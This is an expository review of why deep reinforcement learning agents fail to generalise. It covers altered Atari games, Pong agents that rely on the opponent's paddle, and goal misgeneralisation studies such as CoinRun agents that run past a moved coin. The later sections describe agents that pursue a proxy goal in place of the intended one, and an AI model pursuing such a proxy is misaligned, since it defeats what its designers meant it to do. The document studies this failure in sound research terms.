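Mode 4 of Freeway has the same pictures as the default game, but some of the cars speed up and slow down. A person who can cross the default road would hardly need to adjust. Farebrother and colleagues found that DQN agents trained on the default game averaged 31.4 points there but only 15.8 in mode 4. Agents trained from scratch on mode 4 for the same number of frames reached 29.9, so the mode isn't much harder to learn. In mode 1, which has buses and heavier, faster traffic, the default-trained agents scored 0.2.

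The table gives one or two flavours from each of the four games tested. The last column is the score from repeating the single best action for the whole game without looking at the screen.

| Flavour | Trained on default | Trained on default with regularisation | Trained on this flavour | One fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 4 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
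| Space Invaders, mode 1 | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Hero, mode 1 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |

In Freeway's default game, repeating one fixed action scores 23.0 points, nearly three-quarters of what DQN gets. In mode 1, a fixed action scores 5.0 while DQN trained on the default game scores 0.2, so whatever it had learned about the default traffic did harm there. But agents trained on mode 1 itself averaged only 4.8, with enormous differences between runs. The drop in mode 4 is better evidence than the 0.2 in mode 1, because DQN can clearly learn to play mode 4.

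Another good example is Space Invaders, where mode 1 only makes the player's shields slide from side to side. DQN's score fell from 698.8 in the default game to 258.9 in mode 1, not far above the score from repeating one fixed action. Yet agents trained from scratch in mode 1 scored slightly higher than those trained in the default game.

Hero, in which the player searches a series of caves for trapped miners, fits the memorisation view better. Agents trained in the default mode could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4, but they scored almost nothing in mode 1, which starts at level 5, even though that level adds very few new mechanics. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agents had memorised trajectories through the early levels.

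They also tested the agents on the other flavours every 500,000 frames during training. In Freeway's mode 1, test scores first rose along with scores in the default game, then fell as training continued, forming the bell-shaped curve that usually indicates overfitting. In mode 4 the scores levelled off instead of falling, and the other three games showed no clear bell shape. A natural reading is that the agents first learned something general, such as going up and avoiding cars, and then refined it to suit the default traffic. We can't tell from the curve whether they did so by memorising when gaps appear or by relying on features of the cars specific to the default game.

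### Regularisation and a second round of training

If the agents overfitted, the usual precautions against overfitting should help. Farebrother and colleagues used two of them together. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network can't depend on any small group of them. The other, $\ell_2$ regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights to the training error $L$:

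$$L_{\text{reg}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta \rVert_2^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and light dropout, zero-shot scores improved in Freeway and in some flavours of Space Invaders, but fell in Breakout. Even in Freeway's mode 1, where the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8, the agents only did about as well as the fixed action. The team had chosen the strength of both methods by trying many combinations on Freeway, so the results for that game somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

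The gains were much larger when agents could keep learning. Farebrother and colleagues took networks trained on the default flavour and trained them for another 50 million frames on the new one. In Freeway's mode 1, networks first trained with regularisation reached 25.4, and those first trained without it reached 22.5. Agents that started from random weights reached only 7.5 after 100 million frames in that mode. Regularisation helped particularly early on. After 10 million frames on the new flavour, the regularised networks scored 20.2 and the ordinary ones 2.9.

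*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* interprets these results as a sign that regularisation produces more general features. The Freeway result may have a simpler explanation, which the same paper raises for the ordinary weights. Rewards in mode 1 are so rare that an agent with random weights seldom finds any. Copied weights bias the agent towards going up, so it would reach the other side more often and learn faster even if its visual features were poor.

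Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. When the team copied only the three convolutional layers and gave the rest of the network random weights, the agents scored 0.7 in mode 1. Copying the first fully connected layer as well raised the score to 4.9, and copying the whole network raised it to 25.4. The early layers, which do most of the visual processing, were no help on their own. Hero provides better evidence for reusable features. In its mode 1, agents with copied convolutional layers scored 1,949, compared with 1,425 from random weights and 4,105 with everything copied, although scores varied between runs by about 2,000 points.

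### One filled line in Amidar

Many flavours change several things at once. To change one thing at a time, Witty and colleagues wrote a copy of Amidar. The player runs along the lines of a grid, scores for each line segment it covers for the first time, and dies on touching any of five enemies. In the copy, an experimenter can move the player or any enemy, remove enemies or fill in segments before play starts.

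Witty and colleagues sort the states of a game by how an agent could come to meet them. On-policy states are those that the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are those it would meet only by playing differently. Unreachable states are valid positions that no play from the usual start can produce, such as a board on which a distant segment is already filled at the first step. On their definition, an agent generalises to off-policy or unreachable states if two conditions hold for every such state $s$ and action $a$:

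$$\left|\hat{q}(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)\right| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta .$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the agent's estimate of its return, $q_\pi$ is the return it actually gets, and $q^*$ is the best possible return. The thresholds $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small, so the agent has to predict its own return accurately and play nearly as well as possible. Unreachable states are the hardest test because the agent could not have reached them from the usual start, however much it explored.

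The agents used DQN with several later improvements. In one example, the team filled a single segment before the game began, which put the player slightly closer to finishing the board, but the agent's reward dropped to about a tenth of what it had been. Across all the experiments, agents did worst when one to four segments were already filled or when the player started in a random place. In these cases they mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before they had covered a single segment.

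Agents that trained with segments already filled earned 77% of the normal reward, and agents that trained from random starting places earned 90%, so both versions are quite playable. Agents that trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, even though this change seems to simplify the game. Low scores in that version are therefore weak evidence about generalisation.

The agents also predicted value poorly in the states where they played poorly. In ordinary games the error $\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$, the predicted value of a state minus the return that followed, was small and centred on zero. In off-policy and unreachable states the agents always overestimated value, and the more they overestimated it, the less reward they earned.

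Witty and colleagues then measured how far the activity in the network's last layer before the output was from its activity in training states. The distances were greatest for filled segments and random starts, the two changes that hurt the agent's play most. Filling one extra segment therefore shifted the activity well away from what training produced, which suggests that the network's features are too specific, though features that lump different situations together could also cause poor play. The result is a correlation, so the shift in activity may not have caused the poor play. The new situation could have caused both separately.

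These experiments don't clearly separate shortcuts from memorisation. The agents always trained from the same starting position, against enemies that moved on a fixed timetable, so they saw a narrow range of states. An agent that had memorised a route, with some tolerance for small disturbances, would also fail from a random starting position, like the maze agent that stayed stuck in an unfamiliar corner. Beginning each training episode with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling reward in the altered games. Longer training made generalisation slightly worse. Halving the size of the fully connected layers improved it, whereas Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better in Procgen.

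Another test counts against a simple version of the representation view. If agents generalise because they have learned good features, those features should also help them learn a related game. Witty and colleagues froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained only the fully connected layers for 25 million steps, with enemies that moved by a different rule. The agents trained with extra random actions had clearly generalised better than the rest, but they did not consistently do better after this retraining. Either they generalised for some reason other than good visual features, or the useful features were in the retrained layers.

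### The opponent's paddle in Pong

To show that an agent uses a shortcut, a researcher has to identify the cue and test the agent without it. The best example comes from Pong. The computer opponent constantly follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. An agent can therefore return many balls by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's, without following the ball.

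*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) raised this possibility with a custom version of Pong. Agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball often scored the full 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. When the opponent followed the ball only as it approached, the baseline agent still couldn't score more than 15 points after 10,000 rounds. The paper suggests that the first group used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. This is only an inference from how fast the agents learned, and an opponent that always follows the ball might just be easier to beat.

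*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested the idea directly by making the opponent invisible. A DQN agent that completely outplayed the opponent in the normal game could not return the ball when it couldn't see the other paddle. The paper also includes importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game and was aiming past its opponent. They show that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not what the agent used it for.

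The same research group then built *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a general tool for such tests that alters Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step.

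This makes it possible to create a "lazy" opponent. At each step the program compares the ball's current and previous positions. If the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program puts the opponent's paddle back where it hit the ball. The opponent can move again once the agent has returned the ball. The cue is therefore missing when the agent has to predict where the ball will arrive. PPO agents averaged 16.0 in normal Pong and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents that trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so an agent can learn to play well without the cue.

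*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) gives a rival account of what Pong agents learn. It applied a similar kind of map to an agent that won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent could not reach. As the ball approached, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on its own paddle. The paper explains that the ball and the opponent moved in a fully predictable way, so the agent hardly needed to look at them. If so, the agent was relying on something closer to memorisation than to a visual shortcut.

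Both accounts could be right about different agents, and the two sets of maps differ on which objects matter. The changed games are more informative, although each change has a side effect. Making the opponent invisible removes a familiar object from the picture, and freezing its paddle may produce unfamiliar rallies. But these side effects are quite different, and both changes ruined the agents' play, so the simplest explanation is that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

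### Easier games, lower scores

The Atari flavours often make a game harder, which could excuse a lower score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They made 32 variations of 17 games and tested six kinds of agent: DQN, two newer versions of it (MDQN and i-DQN), C51 (which predicts the range of possible returns as well as their average), PPO, and IMPALA (the full training system, not just its network). They trained the PPO agents for 200 million frames and took most of the others from earlier projects. All the tests used sticky actions.

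To find out whether the changes really were easy, the team recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. They could earn a bonus for high scores. After exclusions, the data cover 128 people, or eight or nine per game. (The paper also gives the totals as 30 variations and 134 people. Its detailed tables and its account of the human study support 32 and 128.)

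The table shows some of the scores, first in the original game and then in the changed one. The agents with object layers, in the fourth column, receive a processed picture instead of the raw screen.

| Change | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with object layers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 97 → 96 | −3 → −1 |
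| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 371 → 390 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 19 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 1,800 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 6,211 → 294 | 997 → 674 |

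Scores in different games aren't comparable, so Delfosse and colleagues measure the relative change after subtracting the random floor:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{\left| M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}} \right|}.$$

$M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score from random play, both measured in the original and the modified game. A value of −1 means the agent has lost all of its advantage over random play. By this measure, PPO lost more than half of its advantage in 13 of the 15 games that people also played.

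IMPALA handled the changes best, and its average over the changed games was still above the human one. But a few very high scores outweigh many failures in that average. In StarGunner, a shooting game, IMPALA scored 171,169 and the human participants scored 2,937. IMPALA lost more than half of its advantage in 10 of the 15 games. One of the ten, Bowling, is doubtful because IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, and the result counts as a drop only because the score for random play rose from 63 to 90.

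Of the six kinds of agent that learn from pixels, only IMPALA still beat the lazy opponent, and its score hardly changed. The PPO agents had a network similar to IMPALA's, so the type of network can't be the whole reason for the difference. In Freeway, five of the six kinds of agent failed when the traffic stopped. PPO scored 8 points, the most of the five, and DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN scored almost none.

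When Delfosse and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders slightly to one side, DQN's score dropped from 4,173 to 475. This supports the earlier result from the game's built-in modes, so two research teams have found, by different methods, that DQN depends heavily on where the shields are. PPO lost only about a fifth of its advantage from the same change, so agents don't have to learn such a heavy dependence.

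### Agents that receive objects

Delfosse and colleagues also tested PPO agents that receive information about objects instead of raw pixels. Some get simplified pictures in which plain shapes stand for the objects. The agents with object layers, for example, get a separate layer for each type of object, so the original colours are gone. Others get only a list of the objects' types and positions.

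Agents with object layers generally lost less. PPO with object layers lost more than half of its advantage in 8 of the 15 games, compared with 13 for ordinary PPO. The difference is clearest where only appearance changed. Turning the boxer red made ordinary PPO useless but barely affected PPO with object layers. Changing the colours in River Raid cut ordinary PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, below the score from random play, while the agents with object layers still scored about 8,000. In Amidar, changing the player's figure cut ordinary PPO's score from 1,052 to 271, while the score with object layers fell from 527 to 510.

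This is the strongest evidence in the study for features that depend on incidental cues, because the rules and layout stayed the same and both kinds of agent learned with the same algorithm. However, ordinary PPO receives the screen in greyscale, so a change of colour becomes a change of brightness, which may make an object faint to the agent even if it is obvious to a person. The picture-based object agents also trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million and often had lower scores to begin with. Since longer training slightly reduced generalisation in Amidar, the difference in training time may account for part of their advantage.

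Turning all the bricks in Breakout red didn't hurt PPO, whose score went from 391 to 413, but turning the paddle and ball red reduced its score to 4. So PPO had learned to ignore the colour of the bricks, even though it never varied in training.

Object information helped much less when the game's events changed. Ordinary and object-based PPO agents alike scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies and in Seaquest without enemies. In Pong, the agents that received a list of object positions went from 19 to −20 against the lazy opponent, the worst result of any agent. The list gave them the exact position of the opponent's paddle in every frame, so the shortcut was as easy to use as ever. ScoBots, another object-based agent, went from 16 to 17. A clean description of the objects removes shortcuts based on colour, but the agent still has to work out which object to follow. (Whether object masks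 are a good remedy is a separate question.)

### What a lower score can show

People use everyday experience to decide which changes count as simplifications. They know, for example, that a stationary car is safer than a moving one. An agent trained only with moving cars has had no chance to learn this. It may fail when the cars stop because its training didn't cover that situation, even if it didn't rely on a misleading cue.

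The human study is the main reply to this objection. Delfosse and colleagues ran it to check that the variations were true simplifications, and people's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. But the comparison with agents favours people for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge. People always played the changed version last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played it, while the agents could not learn during the test. The human scores are also very uncertain because each game had eight or nine players. In Amidar, the 95% interval for the changed version runs from 52 to 930.

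People did worse in two games. In Bank Heist, where police cars replaced two of the banks, their average score fell slightly, from 269 to 242, while all five pixel-based agents scored zero (the team had no C51 agent for this game). In Ms. Pac-Man, people's average fell by about a third, from 997 to 674, so the new maze was evidently not easier for them. (In the smaller 2024 study, with as few as three people per game, human scores in Ms. Pac-Man had risen.) On a poster about the later study, Delfosse and colleagues distinguish strict simplifications from changes that don't affect difficulty, and a different maze seems to be the second kind. But ordinary PPO lost 98% of its advantage over random play in the new maze, far more than people did. *HackAtari* attributes a similar drop in the earlier study to agents following a remembered pattern because they haven't learned to navigate. This is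 the memorisation view, so some of the evidence from these changed games supports that view too.

Agents that train on the changed game are a fairer comparison than people, since they have no prior knowledge either. Delfosse and colleagues included them in the 2024 study, with 10 million frames of training:

| Change | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on change | Trained and tested on change |
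|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, PPO could learn the changed version well, so the low scores in the middle column are failures to generalise. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, agents trained on the changed version also scored zero. The changes removed the events that had earned the agents their points, and PPO never discovered the remaining rewards. A score of zero in these two games shows that the agents hadn't learned to finish the level, but it is not evidence of a shortcut in their features.

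Even a real failure to generalise doesn't identify the cue responsible. PPO failed in Freeway when all the cars stopped, but in another variation, where they stopped at the edge of the screen, it scored 39, better than in the original game. PPO could therefore cross the road without moving traffic, so the failure has something to do with where the cars were. Finding out exactly what would take further experiments that move the cars a little at a time. The Pong failure is the only one in these studies that researchers have traced to a particular object by changing that object in two different ways.

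Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) made such experiments easier in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. The 2024 tool can change only what the console keeps in its memory, which doesn't include, for instance, the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games performed worse under most of the changes, including ones that simplified the game. This result comes from the same group, so it isn't independent confirmation. Some changes also alter the goal or the best strategy, which makes scores before and after hard to compare, and *JAXtari* concedes this part of the objection. It recommends reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately.

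The original Kangaroo game rewards the player for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the joey at the top of the level. An agent that stays at the bottom and punches monkeys earns real points, and its features may track the monkeys accurately. Even if its representation were entirely sound, it would score zero once the monkeys were gone.

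## The view that training leaves the goal ambiguous: the moved coin

The Kangaroo example suggests another explanation, that training may never have separated the intended goal from a proxy that merely accompanied reward. An agent that pursues the proxy can recognise everything on the screen and play unfamiliar levels with skill, yet still earn no reward.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun is well suited to testing this idea because its coin always lies at the far right, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun for 200 million steps. They then moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach and changed nothing else. The agents still jumped the pits and dodged the enemies, but they usually went straight past the coin to the end of the level. Memorisation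 is unlikely to explain this, because the agents had trained on so many levels.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often on the way. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so the paper's claim that they generally ignore it "completely" is slightly too strong.

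"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also reports results for agents trained with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory, and ten random seeds. Their agents trained on nearly 100 million levels and still ran past the moved coin. They earned almost identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected it only by accident. But agents that trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect it wherever it lay.

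For a third test, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and ran it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that moves or jumps to the right at random, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50%. With that many levels, the difference of 3.6 points is too large to be chance. But the script can't avoid monsters or lava, so the trained agent may owe its small lead to surviving longer. The invisible coin is a better control because it leaves the agent's other skills in place.

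A blind script does nearly as well on these levels as an agent that collects 59% of the coins, so the agent's raw score is easy to misread as partial success.

### Moving right or moving to the wall

Agents that go to the end of the level might have learned to keep moving right, or to reach the tall wall that always stands beside the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was moving right rather than seeking the wall.

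The critic had learned something different from the actor. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, it predicted much higher value at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, predicted value peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, where the coin normally lies. An actor that followed the critic's values would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

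The actor and critic can disagree because PPO uses the critic only during training. In the training levels, moving right is the same as approaching the wall, and the episode ends at the coin, so the actor had no chance to learn to stop. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values.

The critic's behaviour is harder to interpret than the actor's, because no training level showed the area beyond the wall. The critic's predictions might have dropped there simply because the picture was unfamiliar. The actor and critic share their convolutional layers in these agents, yet they learned different proxies from the same visual features, which is hard to explain by poor features alone.

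### Defining a wrong goal

The hard part of defining goal misgeneralisation is saying when an agent is pursuing a different goal and not simply playing badly. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two ways of explaining a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One explanation treats the player as an agent with a goal, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules:

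$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and weights the probability that something pursuing $R$ would produce this trajectory by how plausible $R$ was beforehand, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The second does the same for devices $d$. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the changed environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Bayes' rule then indicates which goal fits best, since the probability of $R$ given the trajectory is proportional to $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

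Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. A device in this grid reacts only to the type of cell it is facing. In the table's middle columns, lower numbers mean better explanations.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
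| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and moves at random when off it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation correctly separates a wrong goal from a loss of skill, but the trajectories came from scripts written to show each kind of behaviour, not from trained agents. Langosco and colleagues didn't run the calculation on their CoinRun agents, and they concede that it soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose. The CoinRun result rests on people watching what the agents did, so the formal definition supports it less than one might expect.

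The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "low reward", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. This is a practical problem in CoinRun, where we need a coin-blind comparison to see that 59% is low.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count it as capable if a little extra training would enable it to do the task well. One of their examples is an agent in a 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and that learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent could still get around the obstacles, but it followed the partner, collected penalties and scored far below random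 play.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in mazes. In one experiment, they trained a mouse on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still found its way to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. With larger regions, the agent did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but it continued to use location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. CoinRun agents needed much less variety, so the amount required depends on the game.

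In another maze game, the target was placed at random so that its location could not serve as a cue. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. In trials where the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$). It seemed to have learned to pursue a colour rather than a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training over 1,000 agents and running more than 10 million test episodes. They found that the original test was flawed because shrinking the picture to the agent's 64-by-64 view made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects and used small 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent.

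The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. This is probably because an agent receives the screen as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green grid alone can hardly see a red line, so it goes to the gem. It can see both a green line and the gem, so it may choose between them by shape.

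Further tests on plain black backgrounds supported this. Agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and those that favoured green also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). The correlation leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and a few agents behaved very oddly. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line.

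The apparent goal of going to yellow things thus depended largely on which colour grid an agent happened to use. This is close to the shortcut view. It also means that a result from one or two trained agents may not hold for another agent trained on the same game with the same algorithm.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys and uses them up to open chests. Only opening a chest earns reward, so collecting keys is a proxy that is also a step towards the real goal. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys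 partly because an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, which makes keys easier to learn from.

### Why more levels of the same kind cannot help

Extra training levels make memorising less useful, but they don't resolve an ambiguous goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise reason. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the discounted return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$ under the true goal, and $\tilde{J}_c(\pi)$ its return under the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if

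$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde{J}_c(\pi) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} J_c(\pi),$$

meaning that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. On such a level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly already earns all the reward there is, so the learning algorithm has nothing to correct. A thousand more such levels, or 100 million, provide no correction either. Held-out levels from the same generator are non-distinguishing too.

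Training on more levels may even be necessary for this failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills. An agent that had only memorised a few levels would lack the skill to pursue even the wrong goal in a new one.

Including a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose these levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as the best policy on the other levels and falls short by at most 1 on these, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop at the proxy policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this result, which shows only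 that training can end with the wrong goal.

They used PPO to train agents on three maze games. When the proxy was reaching a corner or collecting keys, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the proxy from the intended goal before agents generalised properly. When the proxy was a dish that normally sat in the same place as the cheese, about 1% was enough. The 2% in CoinRun falls between these figures.

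The same paper tests a way of making rare levels count for more. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return that the agent gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \Lambda}\left[ \max_{\pi'} J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) \right],$$

where $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels that an adversary chooses. If the agent heads for the corner regardless of the cheese, the adversary can pick levels where that fails. In theory a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any distribution of the available levels. In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and replays them. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all such methods generalised properly with 1% distinguishing levels.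 In the keys game, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

If no training level puts the two goals in conflict, replaying levels can't help. In that case, the adversary succeeded only when its edits could produce levels where the goals conflict. Success therefore depended on whether the agent ever trained on such a level.

This still doesn't explain why agents learn the corner and not the cheese, since both fit. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory. They treat learning as a trade-off between regret and complexity. After $n$ episodes, an idealised Bayesian learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

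$$nG + \lambda \log n,$$

where $G$ is the policy's average regret and $\lambda$ measures its complexity, roughly by how precisely the network's weights must be set to produce it. A simple policy with more regret can win early on. A more complex one with less regret takes over after about $n^*$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in regret}}.$$

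They trained agents on an open grid with the cheese in the top left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the rest. With the cheese placed at random in 60% of episodes, one agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese where it could, and finally to go directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change and the estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts.

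When the cheese is always in the corner, the two policies have the same regret, so the denominator is zero and the learner never switches between them. If going to the corner is the simpler policy, more training only strengthens the learner's preference for it. The link between this ideal learner and ordinary training is still a conjecture, and the experiments used one simple game.

Information from outside the original levels can also resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent, ACE, that looks for more than one explanation of its past rewards. After ordinary training, it explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and compared images from them with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person can then choose between them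 by looking at an example of each. After that choice, ACE trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using its own estimate of the reward, and got the coin in 71.70% of new moved-coin levels. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got the coin in 65.42%.

The second agent had no information about which candidate was right, and it still did better than the standard agent's 59.13%. However, neither version was tested zero-shot, because both had already encountered moved coins. The method is also proprietary, and the company that owns it ran the test, so outside researchers can't easily check which part of the method produced the gain.

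### Predicting which goal an agent learns

If the training levels don't determine the goal an agent learns, something else must, and the result may be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict it for PPO agents in small mazes. Each agent trained to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. The main analysis covers 108 agents, and the full data set has 298, some of which trained with a distracting object in the maze. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal.

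Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. Brown and Young tested for this by giving each object a score for each agent, in the way that chess ratings work, so that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

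Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result, and crosses mattered most. Agents kept some preference for features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent developed a stronger preference for it and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would learn less about rings than one that started with a blue cross.

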